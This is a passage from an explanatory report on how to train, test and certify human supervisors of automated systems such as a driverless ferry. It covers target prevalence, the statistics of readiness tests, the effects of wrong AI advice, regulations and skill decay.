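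*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), a very large effect. Their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not change reliably. Professional screeners and radiologists showed no reliable difference from novices, so expertise is unlikely to prevent this shift.

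The true shift may be somewhat smaller. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

Feedback made the shift larger. When people hear after every case whether they were right, and nearly every case is normal, they mostly hear that they were right to report nothing. Without feedback, the shift was smaller, and in a study of road hazards it disappeared. In some tasks where people sort items one at a time, they even count more items as targets when targets become rare. A ferry supervisor probably gets the kind of feedback that enlarges the shift, because each safe arrival seems to confirm that she was right not to intervene.

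These results apply to supervisors only by analogy. An X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener has decided, while a kayak may be visible for less than a minute. Paavola and Moore note in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* that most experiments use still displays and separate trials of about two seconds, whereas a lifeguard watches continuously. A ferry supervisor's job is more like the lifeguard's.

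### The same ability with a different criterion

A calculation shows how far detection can fall without any loss of ability. Suppose a supervisor who reviews recorded crossings has a sensitivity of 2.5. In the model used earlier for the trainee with 100 crossings, the bell curve for normal crossings is centred at 0, so the curve for failures is centred 2.5 standard deviations above it.

On the same scale, the criterion that keeps the total cost of her errors lowest is:

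criterion = sensitivity ÷ 2 + ln(odds against a failure × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) ÷ sensitivity

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Half the sensitivity is the midpoint between the curves, and the rest of the formula raises the criterion when failures are rare and lowers it when misses have serious consequences.

1. **Half the crossings contain a failure, and both errors cost the same.** The odds against a failure are 1 to 1, and ln(1) is 0, so the criterion is 2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25. This is 1.25 standard deviations below the centre of the failure curve, and 89.4% of the curve lies above it. She detects 89.4% of failures.
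2. **One crossing in 100 contains a failure, and both errors cost the same.** The odds are now 99 to 1. Since ln(99) is 4.60, and 4.60 ÷ 2.5 is 1.84, the criterion rises to 3.09. This is 0.59 above the centre of the failure curve, so she detects only 27.8% of failures.
3. **One crossing in 100 contains a failure, and a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm.** The logarithm is now of 99 × 1 ÷ 100, or 0.99, which gives −0.01. Dividing by 2.5 barely moves the criterion from the midpoint, to 1.246, and detection returns to 89.5%.

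A supervisor could make the fewest errors overall by missing most failures. The table shows why, using 10,000 crossings, 100 of which contain a failure.

| Criterion | Failures missed | False alarms | Total errors | Cost if a miss counts as 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25, suited to training | 11 | 1,046 | 1,057 | About 2,100 |
| 3.09, fewest errors at work | 72 | 10 | 82 | About 7,200 |

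A supervisor who moves from the first row to the second makes fewer mistakes overall. But if each missed failure could kill a kayaker, she should stay in the first row and accept nearly 12 needless alarms for every failure she catches. An employer who complains about needless stops will push her towards the second row.

People don't shift exactly as the formula predicts. If the searchers in the 2005 experiment favoured neither answer when half the displays contained a tool, their 7% miss rate implies a sensitivity of about 2.95. The formula then predicts that they would miss about 53% of the tools at 1% prevalence, but they missed 30%. The formula also leaves out mind wandering and searches that end too soon, so it cannot predict any particular supervisor's performance.

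A supervisor also can't simply choose the right criterion once someone has told her how bad a miss would be. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* says that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over how they respond to rarity, even when they know the target is important. It suggests that rarity may explain about half of the cancers missed in breast screening.

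A high score in failure-rich training therefore does not predict how well a trainee will detect failures at work. Two trainees may both catch 89% of failures on the course, but one may later catch far fewer than the other because her criterion for reporting a failure shifts further. A school cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because it does not know how far each trainee's criterion will shift.

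Making failures rare throughout the course would also be a poor approach. Trainees would see too few failures to learn from, and if an instructor confirmed after every uneventful crossing that nothing had gone wrong, trainees would learn not to expect failures.

### Short bursts of failures

If the criterion follows recent experience, a short period with many failures might bring it back down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tested in 2007, including slower responses, searching in pairs and mixing in other targets that were common. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was to interrupt the ordinary work, in which people received no feedback, with bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback on whether they had been right. The bursts also increased false alarms, as a lower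 criterion should.

In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) had the screeners examine X-rays of five sets of bags, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Guns, knives and bombs were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected a larger share of them in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice may explain some of this, since the fifth set came last.

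Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether the extra targets have to come in a burst. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Half the students also had a burst of 50 extra displays in the middle of the task, 25 of them with a T. The others had 50 extra displays scattered through the task, all with a T. Both groups were told how they did on the extra displays, and both detected more of the ordinary targets than in a session without extras. The two methods worked about equally well.

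In the next experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared in the extra displays. The more often a letter appeared there, the more its detection improved in the ordinary displays. When all the extra targets were Ts, detection of Os did not improve.

Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra displays, but did not look at more shapes overall. The extra targets seem to have taught them where to look, not to search more thoroughly. The benefit was also modest, with detection rising from 68% to about 76%.

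In a fourth experiment, extra targets helped even when students received no feedback about them, apparently because the target now seemed more common. But only students who received feedback got better at detecting the letter that appeared less often in the extra displays. Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback, partly because without it, a target that someone misses cannot make targets seem more common.

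False alarms hardly changed in these experiments, so Becker and colleagues suspect that the extra targets improved sensitivity, which would be better than lowering the criterion. However, students raised false alarms on only about 1% of displays, which leaves little room to measure a change. Telling a T from an L is also easier than deciding whether the software has detected a kayak.

A ferry school could most obviously apply this by giving supervisors ten minutes of practice with frequent failures at the start of a shift, away from the live controls, with an explanation after each failure. The practice should include every kind of failure that matters, because practice with frozen cameras may not make supervisors better at noticing kayaks. The gains in these experiments appeared within a session, so practice on the last day of a course is unlikely to still help supervisors months later.

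A more manipulative method is to give people false feedback about their performance. Caruso and colleagues describe one study in which telling people that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses improved their detection. In another, exaggerating how many cancers people had missed in mammograms made them too ready to report one. A supervisor who discovered the deception would also have good reason to distrust her instructors.

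### Threat image projection

Airports put artificial targets into live work with a system called threat image projection. It adds a stored image of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. If the screener reports the threat, she immediately sees a message that it was a test, and if she lets the bag pass, she is shown what she missed. The system records her results, and Becker and colleagues note that US screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take more training.

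The records can show who struggles and when. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of such records in which screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when workload was high. A manager could use this finding to schedule breaks.

Some evidence suggests that projection also improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that did not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, and the US government keeps performance data from its own system secret. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into a breast-screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

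The supervisor in the earlier calculation saw 100 real failures in 10,000 crossings and treated misses and false alarms as equally bad. Adding 1,000 test failures would raise the apparent prevalence from 1% to 10%. If she adjusted perfectly, her criterion would fall from 3.09 to 2.13.

| | Without tests | With 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures detected, out of 100 | 28 | 64 |
| False alarms on normal crossings | 10 | 165 |

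The supervisor would catch 36 more real failures, but she would also raise 155 more false alarms and have to deal with 1,000 tests. That is probably worthwhile if a miss can kill someone and a false alarm causes a minute's delay. It is mostly a nuisance if the faults she reviews are harmless.

The calculation assumes that she cannot tell a test from a real failure. If test images have unnatural edges or come from a small library, screeners may learn to recognise them. Their test scores would then rise, but they would be no better at detecting real weapons. CREST's *What improves people's ability to detect rare targets* expresses doubt that projected images can yet look real enough to make threats seem more common. Even realistic images may not help screeners find a weapon unlike any in the library, since the students who saw only extra Ts became no better at finding Os.

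### Faking failures in live control

An airport can insert a false weapon into a bag's X-ray image fairly safely because the bag can wait. After the screener makes a decision, a message reveals the test, and she can look at the real image again before the bag moves on. Such tests are similarly safe wherever a person approves something before it takes effect. For example, Becker and colleagues suggest adding scans with known cancers to a radiologist's workload. No patient would be worse off as long as the test scans stayed separate from real records.

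Suppose that, in a drill, the company makes the forward camera of a real ferry appear to freeze. The ferry keeps moving, but the supervisor cannot see what is actually ahead while the false picture is on the screen. If she orders the ferry to hold position, the company must either let it stop, perhaps with a ship close behind, or intercept the order. Intercepting it requires a mechanism that blocks stop commands, and that mechanism might one day block one given outside a drill.

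Frequent tests could also teach her to respond too casually. If the last 30 frozen cameras were all tests, she may wait to be told that the next one is a test too, even when it is real. Screeners face the same temptation, but a few seconds' hesitation over a bag does little harm.

A safer arrangement would have the supervisor watch two real ferries and a simulated one, built from recordings and presented in the same way. The simulated ferry could lose its radar or meet a kayak without hiding real events, and ordering it to stop would not affect the real ferries. The supervisor would have to know that one of the three might be simulated, and she would be required to treat every failure as real.

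The simulated ferry would still take some of her attention. The participants in the 1993 experiment monitored well until they had other tasks, and watching a third vessel is another task even if it carries no passengers. The company should give her fewer real ferries while the simulation is running, and stop the simulation as soon as a real ferry needs help. It should also check whether she gets better at noticing problems on the real ferries, because she might only learn which ferry tends to go wrong.

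## Deciding whether a supervisor is ready

At the end of the course, someone has to decide whether the trainee can supervise real ferries alone. The trainee may not face a serious failure on the job for years, so the decision has to be based on a test. A test that includes only a few failures is weaker evidence of readiness than most people expect.

### A test for the ferry supervisor

Suppose the school tests her over two three-hour simulated shifts. She watches three ferries, as she will at work, and ten failures occur. Five affect one function each: detecting objects, classifying them, planning a path, reporting the state of the sensors, and asking for help. She has practised failures of these functions, but not in these forms. The course did not cover the other five, such as a reported position that slowly drifts away from the true one.

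If a trainee catches all five problems drawn from the school's scenarios but only one of the five new ones, she has learned those scenarios but cannot yet apply what she learned to unfamiliar problems. A combined score of six out of ten would not show this.

Nobody tells the trainee when a failure is coming or what it will be. One shift should begin with at least an hour without a failure, since she must be able to notice one after a quiet stretch. To measure false alarms, the test should include about 40 normal crossings, some of which look like failures, such as a ferry waiting at the quay with a still picture. Because trainees talk to each other, the school needs more scenarios than it uses in any one test, and it must never use some of them in teaching.

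The examiner should keep five scores.

| Score | What the examiner records | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | How many of the ten failures she noticed | She looks in the wrong places or does not expect failures |
| False alarms | How many of the 40 normal crossings she interrupted | She needs too little evidence, or does not know what normal looks like |
| Diagnosis | What she thought had failed, and her evidence | Her mental model is wrong |
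| Action | Whether her order suited the failure, and whether she checked that it worked | She needs more practice with the controls |
| Time | Seconds from the first visible cue to an order that works | One of the earlier steps is slow |

Each step depends on the ones before it. If a supervisor detects 90% of failures, diagnoses 90% of those correctly, chooses the right action for 90% of those she diagnoses correctly, and acts in time in 90% of those cases, she deals with 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of all failures. The school then needs to know which step to retrain her on.

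A trainee's slowest response time matters more than the average. If a trainee has 25 seconds to give the order that avoids hitting a kayak, one who averages 20 seconds but once takes 40 has hit the kayak that time.

To score diagnosis, the examiner can pause the simulation after she acts and ask what the camera and the list of detected objects showed. Asking earlier would reveal that something was wrong. The question is worth the interruption because she may have looked without noticing what was there, as some of the Berlin students did.

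Passing the test on the last day of the course shows only what a trainee can do while the training is fresh. The school should test her again later, with new failures, after an interval that depends on how fast her skills decay. She will probably detect a smaller share of failures at work than in the test, because the test's ten failures in six hours are far more than she will see there.

### Hours, quizzes and confidence

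Completed training hours are a poor substitute for such a test. The physicians in Pakistan had completed their 20 hours and still did worse when they received wrong advice. Schools are tempted to use hours because they are cheaper than the test and the easiest measure to record.

Long experience is not sufficient evidence of readiness either. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed a study of 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology. In the five cases where the AI gave wrong advice, their accuracy fell from 51% before they saw the advice to 44% afterwards. Requiring a minimum number of hours can keep out people who have had no practice, but completing those hours does not show that someone is ready.

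A quiz can likewise identify trainees who are not ready. A trainee who does not know that the software mistakes low objects for wakes should not supervise ferries, whatever her other skills. A good score is much weaker evidence that a trainee is ready. In the Dutch autopilot experiment, the group that diagnosed the most failures scored no higher on the theory test than the group that had heard the answers first.

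Confidence is the worst of these substitutes. Most of the people who failed to fix a coding agent's hidden mistakes were confident that the program was right. Liu examined an experiment in which 249 people solved logic problems with AI advice. Among participants who had misjudged their own performance, a tutorial cut the error in self-assessment by about a third. But when the advice was wrong, the tutorial changed the share of correct final answers by only −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0). A modest benefit is still possible, but a trainee may learn to report accurately that she is bad at catching errors without getting better at catching them. Her report would still help the school decide whether she needs more practice.

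### What ten out of ten proves

Suppose the trainee detects all ten failures in the test. Her true miss rate, the share she would miss over a very long run of such failures, could still be well above zero. If that rate is *m*, and it applies to each failure independently, her chance of detecting *n* failures in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

To find the highest miss rate that the test has not ruled out at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

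(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With ten failures, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, which makes *m* 0.259, or 26%. A supervisor who misses about a quarter of failures would score ten out of ten once in every twenty tests. This does not mean that the trainee probably misses that many. Her true rate may be 2%, but ten failures are too few to show that.

| Failures in the test, all detected | Highest miss rate not ruled out |
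|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

To show with 95% confidence that her miss rate is below 5%, a supervisor needs to detect 59 system failures in a row, because 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.049. For longer tests with no misses, dividing 3 by the number of system failures in the test gives approximately the upper limit on her miss rate. If she misses one, she needs 92 detections out of 93.

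Such a strict test would also fail good supervisors. Someone with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance (0.98⁵⁹) of detecting 59 in a row. The school could run a longer test that allows a few misses, but that would cost even more.

Letting people retake the test causes a different problem. A trainee who misses 26% of failures has a 5% chance of a perfect score on the ten-failure test. If she can take it five times and does not improve, her chance of at least one perfect score is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%. The examiner therefore has to record every attempt, not just the one she passed.

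The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Even if she leaves all 40 normal crossings alone, her true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate, she would cause about 70 needless stops a year if she supervised 1,000 crossings.

All these figures are valid only if the test failures resemble real ones. A test with ten frozen cameras covers only one kind of failure, so a perfect score on it doesn't show that a supervisor would catch a failure involving a kayak. The figures also don't account for failures that nobody thought to include in the test.

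### When nobody can run 59 failures

A test with 59 failures would take each trainee about 35 hours at a rate of ten failures every six hours. By the second day, she would expect a failure every half hour, so the test would not represent her job well.

One solution is to pool trainees' results. If 20 trainees face three failures each and detect all 60, the school can conclude that their average miss rate is probably below 5%. This is useful evidence about the course, but much weaker evidence about each trainee. Suppose 19 of them never miss a failure and the twentieth misses half. She has a one in eight chance of detecting all three of hers, in which case the school would see a perfect result and sign her off with the rest.

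The 60 results are not quite independent either, because a trainee who misses one failure is more likely to miss another. A common correction is:

effective number of trials = trials ÷ (1 + (trials per person − 1) × correlation)

If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 60 trials count as only about 43 independent ones (60 ÷ 1.4). The highest miss rate not ruled out then rises from 5% to about 7%. The school should also check that people perform alike across software versions and control rooms before pooling those results.

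Pooling is better for finding weaknesses that trainees share. If 12 of the 20 miss the drifting position, the display may make the drift too hard to see, so more practice may be the wrong response.

Short recordings are another way to collect more results. In an afternoon, a trainee can judge 59 one-minute clips of failures, mixed with normal ones. This shows whether she can recognise a failure when she is looking at it, but not whether she would be looking at the right ferry when it happened. She still needs the long shifts to test that, though they can contain fewer failures.

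The company can also accept that it does not know her miss rate and plan accordingly. If it expects four dangerous failures a year, a miss rate of 26% would mean about one missed failure a year. If one is too many, the ferry needs another protection, such as brakes that work without her. Adding a second supervisor would reduce the miss rate to 0.26 × 0.26 = 7% only if the two made mistakes independently, and people who trust the same screen often make the same mistakes.

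Until there is more evidence, the school could limit what the trainee may do. She might supervise one ferry in daylight with an experienced colleague in the room, and take on more as she passes further tests. Each test adds to the evidence of how she handles failures, provided that neither the software nor her skill has changed much between tests.

### Measuring what wrong advice does

A low detection score has two possible causes that call for different training. The trainee may be unable to read the camera image, or she may read it correctly and then change her mind because of the AI's advice. Liu's framework, the Resilience Stress Test, separates the two by recording each person's judgment before and after the AI gives its advice.

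The table gives the results for cases in which the advice was wrong, from three of the five public studies that Liu reanalysed.

| Task | People | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% | −17.2 points |
| Dermatology | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% | −7.1 points |
| Planning trips | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% | −1.6 points |

The trip-planning study shows why the first judgment matters. People's final scores ranged from 21% to 72% across the six versions of the task, but most of that variation existed before anyone had seen the advice. After adjusting for it, Liu found no significant effect of complexity on how much damage bad advice did. The damage had looked greater on complex trips mostly because those trips were harder.

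A school could likewise compare a trainee's judgements before and after she sees the software's advice. If she judges 47% of such cases correctly before the advice and 45% after it, she needs to learn to interpret what the camera shows. If her score drops from 80% to 45%, she needs to practise rejecting the software's account.

The test also has to give the supervisor good advice. In the art study, people who were better at resisting wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right (a correlation of −0.42). Some of them were probably just harder to persuade and had not learned to tell good advice from bad.

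A second form of the test changes the quality of the advice partway through. In a chess study, players made 30 decisions with an AI adviser. For one group, the advice fell from 80% correct to 20% after the twentieth decision. The share of good moves was 69.6% over the ten decisions before the change, 20.8% over the next five, and 32.8% over the last five. Liu divides each later score by the first and averages the results:

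share of performance kept = (20.8 ÷ 69.6 + 32.8 ÷ 69.6) ÷ 2 = 0.385

The players kept about 38% of their performance. Their first choices, made before they saw the advice, did not get detectably worse, so the bad advice almost certainly caused the drop. They had begun to adapt by the end, but of the 48 players whose starting scores were high enough to compare, only about 8% had recovered to 90% of that score. A ferry examiner could test for this by making the list of detected objects less accurate halfway through a shift, without warning, and measuring how long the trainee takes to stop relying on it.

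These measures are not yet good enough to use for deciding who passes. In the art and dermatology studies, each person saw only five wrong recommendations, so someone who caught all five could still have a true miss rate of 45%. Liu also inspected the datasets while developing the method, so the method needs testing on new data. For supervisors, the before-and-after form also asks a trainee to judge the camera picture first, which is the check people tend to skip at work, so she will probably look better than she is. For now, the framework is more useful for comparing two courses or two displays.

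### Measuring what repeated use does

A supervisor's first shift with an automated aid may differ from her hundredth. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, finds that only 51 dealt with this kind of change, and proposes four measures.

Suppose the company adds an aid that highlights objects the software may have missed. On the same day, the company tests four groups of supervisors who differ only in their experience with the aid.

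| Group | Failures detected |
|---|---|
| Has never had the aid | 60% |
| Uses it for the first time | 80% |
| Has used it for three months and still has it | 65% |
| Has used it for three months and has just lost it | 50% |

The immediate effect is the change in score when people first use the aid (80 − 60 = 20 points). The habituation effect is the further change as they keep using it (65 − 80 = −15 points). The global effect is the sum of the two (5 points). The skilling effect is the difference in score between people who have lost the aid and people who never had it (50 − 60 = −10 points).

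A test on the last day of the course would roughly measure the immediate effect. The company would see a gain of 20 points, but after three months the gain would be 5. Its supervisors would also do worse than before whenever the aid broke down.

Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all four effects by randomly assigning some people to have the aid throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop using it at different times. A company with many supervisors could do this as it introduced the aid. But each person can be in only one group at a time, so the results apply to groups and cannot be used to certify an individual. The method also assumes that the algorithm stays the same during the trial, which would not be true if the software were updated often.

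### What the rules require

Regulators could require supervisors to take a course, practice dealing with system failures, or prove that they can deal with them. A person can complete a course without being able to do the job.

**The EU AI Act.** Article 4 used to require companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this requirement from 27 July 2026. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The regulation cites the burden on companies, especially small ones, as the reason for the change. Article 4 now requires some effort at education, but does not require practice or proof that the education worked.

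Article 14 mainly concerns the design of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a modest requirement, since the drivers who crashed on the Swedish carmaker's test track had been told about their system's limits.

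Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The competence requirement could justify a performance test, but the article does not describe one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are still no clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

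The Omnibus delayed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission may limit Article 14 for some products whose own safety laws give equal protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. Neither article applies directly to products under a separate group of laws covering aviation, road vehicles and marine equipment, so the ferry's navigation software may fall outside both.

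US rules for airline pilots are more concrete. The Federal Aviation Administration adopted them in *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), which put more emphasis on flying by hand, recovering from stalls and monitoring. The current text of *§ 121.423 Pilots*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires "extended envelope" training, meaning practice outside the conditions of normal flight.

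Pilots must practise slow flight, flight without reliable airspeed readings, departures and arrivals on instruments, recovery from extreme attitudes, and recovery from a bounced landing. They must fly these by hand or take part in the recovery themselves. This practice must take place in an advanced full-flight simulator unless the regulator approves an alternative for up to 12 months. An instructor also guides them through recovery from a full stall. They repeat the bounced-landing recovery every 36 months and everything else every 24 months.

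The required training includes practice with failures, including the one that began the loss of Air France 447. Pilots must complete it satisfactorily, which gives some evidence that they are ready. But the rule does not require the failures to come as a surprise, and an instructor-guided stall tests recovery much more than recognition. An airline could meet the rule with predictable drills like those that had not prepared the 747 pilots for unfamiliar versions of the events they had practiced.

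**Nuclear plants.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission comes closest to requiring proof of readiness. Its long-standing licensing rules for reactor operators, in Part 55 of its regulations, require a written examination and an operating test. In the operating test, usually held in a simulator, candidates have to interpret alarms and instruments and control the plant in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. But the test contains only a few scenarios, so a candidate who passes could have any of a wide range of miss rates.

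Operators of highly automated reactors may not need this at all. In 2024 the commission proposed lighter requirements for advanced plants that would stay safe without human action. Their operators would work under a general licence, and the plant's owner would train and examine them under a programme that the commission approves. That is reasonable if the plant really can stay safe without them, though Bainbridge would have asked what happens if its designers are wrong about that.

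The United States leaves much of the decision about who is ready to supervise a driverless vehicle to the states. California's 2018 testing rules, which the state has since moved to revise, required manufacturers to teach their test drivers the system's abilities and limits and give them practical experience of recovering from hazardous situations on the road. For remote operators, manufacturers had to run a training programme and certify that each person had completed enough of it to do the job safely. Manufacturers judged their own staff, and the rules set no required detection rate or response time.

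**Weapons.** The training clause of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), requires the department to have adequate training, procedures and doctrine and to review them periodically. The department must also ensure that operators and commanders use all three to understand the system's abilities and limits "in realistic operational conditions". Controls must be easy for trained operators to understand.

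Realistic conditions should include failures, but the clause does not mention practising how to handle them, and it sets no standard for individuals to meet. The directive does require testing of the weapon's hardware and software. After the Patriot incidents, it would make sense to test the crew and the weapon together.

These requirements may be changing. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* treats the update mainly as a chance to tighten definitions, which would not by itself change what operators have to prove.

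| Rule | Training | Practice with failures | Proof of a person's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 4 | Measures to support AI literacy | Not required | Not required |
| EU, Article 14 | Mainly a design rule | Not required | Not required |
| EU, Article 26 | "Necessary" training | Not specified | Competence, but no stated test |
| US airline rule | Required | Required | Satisfactory completion |
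| US nuclear licence | Required | Required | Written examination and operating test |
| California, 2018 | Required | Hazardous road situations, for test drivers | The manufacturer's own certificate |
| Directive 3000.09 | Required | Realistic conditions, failures not specified | None stated in the training clause |

Aviation and nuclear power demand more of supervisors than the rules written for AI do. These older industries have had decades of accidents and fairly stable machines from which to work out which failures supervisors should practise. A regulator who writes one rule for hiring software, medical devices and power grids cannot list the failures for each, but could require the people who use each system to list its failures and test their supervisors on them.

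### Whether mandatory oversight gives false assurance

Some critics think that requiring a human supervisor can make matters worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. A person supervising an AI agent may receive more information than anyone could read, and so many approval requests that she stops paying attention to them. They note that official frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

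Having a trained supervisor may lead a company to put a risky system into service that it would otherwise have held back. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. A certificate may strengthen that illusion, because the manager sees that the supervisor has passed and the public hears that a human is in charge. If the ferry then hits someone, the supervisor takes the blame.

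Defenders of mandatory oversight can reply that this is an argument against bad oversight. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and a supervisor's presence does not show that harm has been reduced. Mitchell and colleagues do not want to remove the supervisor either. They ask developers to build pauses and better displays into their systems, and employers to rotate staff, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. If the ferry company dropped its supervisor, the kayaker would depend entirely on software that had misclassified him as a wake.

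The reply succeeds only if failing the test has consequences. The objection applies in full to a rule that accepts a certificate of attendance, because almost everyone who attends will get one. A better rule would require the company to test ordinary supervisors before the system went into service, as Boeing could have tested ordinary pilots, and to keep the ferry in port if too many failed. None of the three EU articles clearly requires this, though regulators could perhaps interpret "competence" to require it.

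Even without a new rule, the person who signs off on a supervisor can reduce the false assurance by recording what the test found. For the ferry supervisor, the record might state that she detected all ten failures and interrupted none of 40 normal crossings while watching three ferries for six hours with a particular version of the software. It should also state that she may still miss up to 26% of such failures. This would give a manager less excuse for assigning her ten ferries than a record saying only that she is qualified.

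## Keeping skills after deployment

A supervisor who passes her test in spring may not face a serious failure until winter. The better the ferry's software works, the less often she steers by hand, traces a fault or overrules a label, but she will need all of these skills when it fails. Bainbridge predicted that such skills would fade. Later studies give some idea of how fast, though most measured skills unlike a supervisor's.

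### Lost, never learned or not used

Suppose a supervisor diagnosed eight out of ten faults at the end of her course, but only five out of ten six months later. The drop may be due to skill decay, the loss of a trained skill through lack of practice. Or she may still have the skill but look less closely because the software usually finds the faults for her. A colleague who also scores five may never have learned to diagnose faults, perhaps because she always trained with the software's help.

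Help during training can leave people less able to work without it. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which school students practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot. In a later exam without the chatbot, they did worse than students who had practised on their own. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem.

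To tell these explanations apart, the school needs the supervisor's score from the end of the course and her score from a later test in which she knows the software is off. If she scored badly at the end of the course, she needs teaching. If she did well then but badly on the later test, she has lost the skill and needs practice. If she does badly in ordinary work but well when she knows the software is off, she still has the skill, and more practice will not make her use it.

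### How fast skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 results from studies that tested people after training and again after a period without practice. It expressed each change in standard deviations, so −1 means the average score fell by as much as scores typically vary between people.

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) repeated the analysis with studies from the same era, but only for skills that involve movement, such as steering or inserting a breathing tube. The table shows both sets of averages, with the number of results in brackets.

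| Time without practice | All skills (Arthur and colleagues) | Accuracy of motor skills (Tatel) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | +0.02 (3) | Included in the next row |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
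| More than 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Neither column falls smoothly, probably because researchers studied different tasks at different intervals. The figures do not mean that people lost more skill in two weeks than in three months. Very few studies measured skill after more than a year, and Arthur and colleagues give the loss for that period as 1.4 in their text and 1.27 in their table. They also write that the average person was then performing at less than 92% of the earlier level, which seems to be a mistake. A loss of 1.4 standard deviations puts the average person below about 92% of people who have just finished training, but it does not measure the percentage of skill lost.

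Tatel then added newer studies, many of them from medicine, and fitted a straight line to the results. For accuracy, the line is roughly:

loss in standard deviations = 0.25 + 0.08 × months without practice

This gives a loss of about 0.5 after three months, 0.7 after six and 1.2 after a year. Speed declined by about 0.06 a month. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), Tatel and Phillip Ackerman's article based on this work, estimates that people lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months and half of the speed after about 13 months.

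An employer could easily read too much into these figures. Nearly half of the intervals in Tatel's data were shorter than a week, and only 29 of 493 were longer than six months. The length of the interval explained about 14% of the variation in accuracy results, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. Tatel also left out tests in which people only had to say or recognise the right answer, so the line may apply to steering a ferry by hand, but not to noticing a kayak or working out which sensor has failed.

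### What fades fastest and what slows it

Arthur and colleagues included thinking tasks, and skill at these declined more than skill at physical tasks, with average losses of 1.15 and 0.75. Accuracy also declined much more than speed (1.00 against 0.32). A supervisor may therefore respond to a fault almost as quickly as before but choose the wrong response. In Tatel's larger set of motor skills, however, the monthly rates of decline in accuracy and speed did not differ significantly.

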